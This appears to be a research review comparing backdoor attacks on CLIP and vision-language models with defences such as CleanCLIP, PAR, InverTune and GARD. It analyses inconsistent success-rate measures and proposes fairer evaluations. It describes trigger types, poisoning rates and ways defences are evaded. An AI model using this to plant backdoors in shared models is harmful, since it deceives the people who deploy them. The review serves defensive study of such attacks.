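In the table, "authors" means the team behind the attack ran the test, "others" means another team did, and a dash means we know of no test. "Ported" marks a version of the attack that another team built for a different kind of model.

| Attack | Clean fine-tuning | Model inspection | Trigger inversion | Input purification | Training-data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
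| Fixed patch | Others | Others | Others | Others | Others |
| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | Authors, others | Authors | Others | Others | Authors, others |
| BadCLIP++ | Authors | Authors | – | – | Authors |
| ToxicTextCLIP | Authors | – | – | – | Authors |
| Prompt BadCLIP | Authors, others (ported) | Authors | Authors, others | Others (ported) | Others (ported) |
| C² | Authors | Authors | – | Authors | Authors |
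| CTP | – | – | – | Authors | – |
| CGUB | – | – | – | – | – |
| BadSem | Authors | – | – | – | – |
| CBV | – | Authors | Authors | – | – |

Model inspection here includes detectors such as DECREE and methods that prune suspicious parts of a network. It overlaps with trigger inversion, because DECREE also searches for a trigger pattern. The table omits methods that only flag suspicious input images, such as BDetCLIP, and the federated attacks, where the server filters prompts instead of data.

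Below the first row, 22 of the 45 cells are empty, and CTP, CGUB and BadSem account for 13 of them. Some of the missing tests would need few resources. Clean fine-tuning is the first thing many users do with a downloaded model, but there is no known test of it on CTP, CGUB or CBV. There is also no known test of trigger inversion on a concept trigger, and no known independent test of BadCLIP++, which has the highest reported success rates after fine-tuning.

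The results also vary with who ran the test. Dual-embedding BadCLIP looks durable in tests by the team that proposed it and easy to remove in tests by teams with their own defences. Both findings can be true, but each team chose the settings and which attacks or defences to test against.

### Why percentages from different papers can't be ranked

The papers assume attackers with different powers. In ToxicTextCLIP they can only add image-text pairs to web data, while in Prompt BadCLIP they run the training. The poisoning rate also means different things in different papers. BadCLIP++ altered 1,500 of 500,000 pairs, or 0.3%. When *CLIP-Inspector* adapted older attacks to prompt learning, it poisoned 10% of the pictures, which is only 80 pictures for a task with 50 classes and 16 pictures per class. Prompt BadCLIP has no poisoning rate in the usual sense, because its training uses every picture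 both with and without the noise.

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the task. *GARD*, a defence paper from November 2026, measured the ASR of dual-embedding BadCLIP in zero-shot classification and image-text retrieval, using the same ViT-B/32 encoder for both.

| Defence | ASR in classification (%) | ASR in retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94 | 100.00 |
| CleanCLIP | 77.48 | 99.32 |
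| PAR | 19.59 | 99.34 |
| InverTune | 4.70 | 2.74 |

PAR, the fine-tuning method from *Perturb and Recover*, removes most of the backdoor when measured on classification but almost none of it when measured on retrieval.

Retrieval scores also depend on how many results the experimenters look at. Liang, Jing and colleagues tested the same attack after CleanCLIP fine-tuning on COCO captions and report 58.90% if the target must come first, but 95.94% if it may appear anywhere in the first ten.

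In their house-number results, the ranking of the attacks depends on the measure. The dataset has no banana class, so they used two substitute measures. The first counts every wrong answer, and the fixed patch scores higher on it than BadCLIP++ (86.92% against 84.76%). The second counts only pictures assigned to the most commonly predicted class, and BadCLIP++ scores higher on it (76.85% against 61.55%). The first is a poor measure of a backdoor because a clean model already misclassifies almost 39% of the house numbers.

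Other papers measure attack success in still other ways. C² tests only on pictures that score above a concept threshold. CGUB counts an attack as successful if the caption lacks the word "cat", and BadSem does so if the attack works on at least one of several questions.

Surveys can also introduce errors. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) compares attacks by broad ranges such as "High (>90%)", and puts Carlini and Terzis in that range although the original backdoor experiment reached about 50%. Its tables also list CleanCLIP, a defence, among the attacks.

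### Six attacks under one protocol

The GARD paper comes closest to a common test for attacks on CLIP's image encoder. It applies every defence to the same checkpoints, six backdoored models on each of two encoders, and measures ASR on ImageNet pictures from outside the target class. The attacks are a fixed patch, dual-embedding BadCLIP, BadEncoder, two simple patterns spread over the whole image, and BadVision, a 2025 attack by Liu and Zhang that uses faint, optimised noise.

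GARD is a form of fine-tuning. For each clean picture $x$, it searches for faint noise and for a patch that move the picture's vector as far as possible. It then trains the encoder to lower $1-\mathrm{sim}(f(x'),f(x))$ for each altered picture $x'$, treating the clean vector $f(x)$ as fixed, while CLIP's usual loss keeps pictures and captions aligned. It does not infer the target or reconstruct the trigger.

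The table gives ASRs for three of the attacks.

| Defence | Fixed patch, ViT-B/32 (%) | Dual-embedding BadCLIP, ViT-B/32 (%) | BadVision, ViT-B/32 (%) | Fixed patch, ResNet-50 (%) | Dual-embedding BadCLIP, ResNet-50 (%) | BadVision, ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.92 | 99.94 | 99.56 | 99.47 | 99.38 | 84.71 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 44.09 | 89.61 | 38.14 | 35.55 | 89.68 | 11.49 |
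| CleanCLIP | 31.46 | 77.48 | 18.35 | 21.95 | 19.97 | 28.74 |
| PAR | 41.16 | 19.59 | 11.81 | 0.97 | 2.50 | 2.10 |
| InverTune | 6.10 | 4.70 | 55.70 | 5.61 | 6.06 | 33.45 |
| GARD | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

On the vision transformer, dual-embedding BadCLIP is the hardest of the three to remove with CleanCLIP, the fixed patch is the hardest with PAR, and BadVision is the hardest with InverTune. On the ResNet-50, CleanCLIP removes the optimised patch slightly better than the crude one. No single ranking holds even within one protocol, so an attack's robustness has to be stated for a particular defence and encoder.

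The comparison has weaknesses because it comes from a team with its own defence to promote and the defences used different clean data: 500,000 image-caption pairs for CleanCLIP and PAR, 50,000 ImageNet pictures for InverTune and 20,000 for GARD. The team did repeat the vision transformer tests with the same 20,000 pictures for every method. Dual-embedding BadCLIP then succeeded 99.92% of the time against CleanCLIP and 99.86% against PAR, so both defences depend heavily on the amount or type of clean data. The clean accuracy reported for dual-embedding BadCLIP after clean fine-tuning also looks doubtful, because it is 56.99% on both encoders and, on the ResNet-50, about two points above that of every other attack in the row.

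The tests include neither Prompt BadCLIP nor a concept trigger.

### A benchmark for models that generate text

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) describes the threat models in earlier work as "highly heterogeneous, and often incomparable". It tests 12 attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with about 1% of the training data poisoned and all model weights trainable by default. The attacks have five goals, including making the model refuse to answer, add a set text to its answer, or name the wrong thing. The table gives ASRs for three simple triggers.

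| Trigger | Model | Refusal (%) | Added text (%) | Wrong concept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word in the prompt | LLaVA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Word in the prompt | Qwen | 99.9 | 100.0 | 77.5 |
| Patch on the picture | LLaVA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.1 |
| Patch on the picture | Qwen | 5.2 | 0.0 | 19.9 |
| Pattern blended over the picture | LLaVA | 97.3 | 93.5 | 70.2 |
| Pattern blended over the picture | Qwen | 64.3 | 29.9 | 36.3 |

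The attack's goal alone can change the ASR by about 30 points, and the choice of model can change it by more than 60. The 17.1% for the patch also overstates its effect, because the backdoored LLaVA named the wrong concept 11.2% of the time without the patch. Another of the five goals is to make the model comply with harmful requests. An unmodified LLaVA did that 35.6% of the time, so the patch's 32.3% is not evidence of a backdoor.

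The zeros for added text are surprising next to Shen and colleagues' results. They also used LLaVA-1.5-7B and a BadNets patch, with a set phrase as the goal, and reported ASRs from 55.5% to 99.6%. However, they trained only the adapter, using captions, while *BackdoorVLM* mixes captions, questions and dialogues. Shen and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the training. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, but neither paper tests them separately.

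*BackdoorVLM* tests 12 attacks, but these include neither BadCLIP nor any concept trigger, and its main results involve no defences. It is still a good template for comparing the newer attacks.

### Dual-embedding BadCLIP against CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP

Liang, Jing and colleagues report that dual-embedding BadCLIP remains effective against CleanCLIP but mostly fails against CleanerCLIP, an extension of CleanCLIP that adds deliberately altered captions. Other teams' results only partly support this. All figures are attack success rates (ASRs) on ImageNet.

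| Test by | Encoder | After CleanCLIP (%) | After CleanerCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, Jing and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 89.60 | 1.61 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 89.60 | 17.85 |
| Kong and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 94.44 | – |
| *GARD* | ResNet-50 | 19.97 | – |
| *GARD* | ViT-B/32 | 77.48 | – |

The two identical figures for CleanCLIP are probably a single measurement, but Kong and colleagues' result does support the claim that this attack resists CleanCLIP. GARD's 19.97% is evidence against it, most likely because its CleanCLIP had 500,000 clean pairs, compared with 100,000 in the original attack paper. GARD's target was also "mushroom" instead of "banana". The claim is therefore best supported for a defender with limited clean data.

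CleanerCLIP removes most of the backdoor in both tests, as it did in Sun and colleagues' tests on the same encoder. But their results varied widely on other encoders, so the backdoor may not be as vulnerable to CleanerCLIP on those.

The two teams in the table disagree about which attack CleanerCLIP handles better. Chen and colleagues found that it nearly eliminates the fixed-patch attack, with an ASR of 0.45%, but is less effective against dual-embedding BadCLIP. Liang, Jing and colleagues found the reverse, with an ASR of 38.77% for the fixed patch. Until someone explains this disagreement, there is little point in theorising about why CleanerCLIP's altered captions work so well against BadCLIP's optimised patch.

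### Two attacks with one name

The two papers called *BadCLIP* both appeared at CVPR 2024 and have no authors in common. Tables in later papers usually list either attack as just "BadCLIP". The ASR given for "BadCLIP" is 92.50% after clean fine-tuning in *BadCLIP++* and 0.2% in the paper on C², but these figures are for different attacks on different models.

The reference lists show which attack each paper tests. *BadCLIP++*, *GARD* and Chen and colleagues cite and test the dual-embedding attack. *CLIP-Inspector* and the C² paper cite both attacks and test Prompt BadCLIP. None of the five tests an attack it doesn't cite, so the main risk is that readers confuse the two attacks when comparing the papers' tables.

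In *C² ATTACK*, a version of the C² paper with a detailed appendix, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) describe Prompt BadCLIP as "another version of BadCLIP" and write that it injects a trigger into both encoders. But Bai and colleagues leave both encoders frozen and add only noise to the image.

### How Prompt BadCLIP became a baseline for C²

Prompt BadCLIP works by changing the text vectors, but Hu and colleagues' victim model has no obvious place for a prompt because it uses only CLIP's image encoder and a classification layer. On CIFAR-10, they trained the classification layer and the last nine layers of the encoder for one epoch.

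The appendix doesn't specify what they put there instead. Its entry on the attack summarises Bai and colleagues' paper, including the prompt-generating network, and ends with stray text from a chatbot's interface: "Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses." The implementation section gives one training procedure for the CLIP classifier and describes no special treatment for this baseline.

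They probably kept the optimised noise and trained the image classifier to respond to it. The baseline would then be an ordinary faint-noise backdoor, without the movement of the text vectors that distinguishes the original attack. They may instead have attached a prompt network in some way they don't describe. The 99.6% ASR before any defence shows that the ported attack worked, but not that it worked the same way as Bai and colleagues' attack.

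It is also unclear which defence was used. The main text calls it fine-pruning, the results table calls it fine-tuning, and the appendix describes retraining either the last few layers or the whole model. The defence cut the success rates of all seven rival attacks on CIFAR-10, including the fixed patch, to below 1%. In zero-shot CLIP models, however, clean fine-tuning left the fixed patch's success rate at 35% or more. Prompt BadCLIP's drop to 0.2% therefore probably reflects this kind of classifier and this fine-tuning more than Prompt BadCLIP itself.

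This evaluation can show that retraining removes a faint-noise backdoor from a classifier of this type, but not whether fine-tuning would remove the original backdoor from a prompt network. The autoencoder result, which cut the ASR to 0.4%, is more likely to carry over, because the trigger in both settings is faint noise that a reconstruction could destroy. ABL's 0% has little bearing on the original threat model, where the customer doesn't run the training and so can't use a defence that changes it.

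Porting an attack to another model can also make it look weak before any defence is applied. VLTrojan had an ASR of 2.69% when Liang, Jing and colleagues ported it to CLIP, but between 68.3% and 100% on LLaVA in *BackdoorVLM*. MABA, another attack with triggers in both picture and text, reached 33.49% on CLIP and between 62.5% and 100% on LLaVA. *BackdoorVLM* found that the success of such attacks depends mostly on the text trigger, and a zero-shot CLIP classifier takes no user question that could contain that trigger.

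### Evading a defence and falling outside its assumptions

A defence's failure is good evidence of an attack's strength only if the defence was designed to stop that kind of attack. CleanCLIP is meant to erase visible patches, so dual-embedding BadCLIP's survival in several tests is real evidence of robustness. DECREE searches for a pixel pattern, and C² has none, so we can infer very little from DECREE's failure about how hard the backdoor would be to detect by other means.

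Prompt BadCLIP is a still clearer case, because a detector that calls its untouched image encoder clean has given the right answer.

An experiment in GARD's appendix isolates this kind of failure. It replaced dual-embedding BadCLIP's optimised patch with noise over the whole picture and kept "banana" as the target. InverTune's first step, which GARD describes as using a localised patch, had found "banana" for the original trigger but picked "screen" for the new one, and the ASR fell only from 93.77% to 72.62%. When InverTune was given the right target, the ASR fell to 3.45%, so the defence had failed because it misidentified the target, not because the backdoor was hard to remove.

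*Perturb and Recover* reports a similar result for CleanCLIP, which failed on a blended stripe pattern until the experimenters added stripes to its image augmentations. It still failed on a pattern made of text. A defender who knows the trigger type can often fix the defence, but real defenders seldom know it.

GARD is broader, since it searches for both patches and noise, but it assumes that the vector of each clean picture is correct. With a concept trigger, an unaltered photograph of a lake already has the backdoored vector, so the part of the training that relies on this assumption would help preserve the error. The loss that matches pictures with their true captions would counteract this, but it is not known which effect would be stronger.

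### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start every defence from the same backdoored checkpoints, as GARD's does. It would also give each defender the same clean data, or at least report results for several amounts, and report how sure the defender can be that the data are clean. This certainty matters because adding one poisoned picture to GARD's 20,000 clean ones raised the ASR of dual-embedding BadCLIP from 0.82% to 19.03%. Adding two raised it to 68.68%, and adding 20 raised it to 98.80%.

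The testers should run the triggered pictures through a clean model as well and report the difference,

$$
\text{backdoor effect}=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{backdoored model}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean model}}.
$$

In ShadowFPT, the patch alone succeeded against unpoisoned prompts 49.75% of the time, so subtracting that rate gives about 41 points instead of 90. The same subtraction works for concept triggers, which can't be removed from the image. It would also account for images of aeroplanes that a C² model correctly labels "airplane".

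Each attack should then be tested against a defence adapted to it, which attack papers rarely do. The repair in *CLIP-Inspector* is already such a defence for Prompt BadCLIP, and fine-tuning on mismatched questions could be one for BadSem. Defence papers already test against adapted attacks. The GARD paper, for example, tests two versions each of dual-embedding BadCLIP and BadVision that anticipate GARD's training, and GARD still reduced the ASR to below 1% in all four cases.

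For C², it would be an audit of labels by concept. With $T_k$ for the 1% of training pictures that score highest for concept $k$, the defender computes for every class $c$

$$
\Delta_k(c)=\Pr(\text{label is }c\mid x\in T_k)-\Pr(\text{clean CLIP predicts }c\mid x\in T_k).
$$

Suppose all the pictures with the most water carry the label "boat", but a clean CLIP model detects boats in only 30% of them. The difference is 0.7, which would be hard to explain by ordinary labelling mistakes. For CTP, the defender would check whether captions for the top pictures share an odd phrase.

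The attacker should also be allowed to adapt to the defense here. They could choose a concept that isn't on the defender's list or, as in Xu and colleagues' generative attack, a feature that has no name. We would learn far more about concept triggers from the ASR measured after this adaptation than from another failed patch detector.
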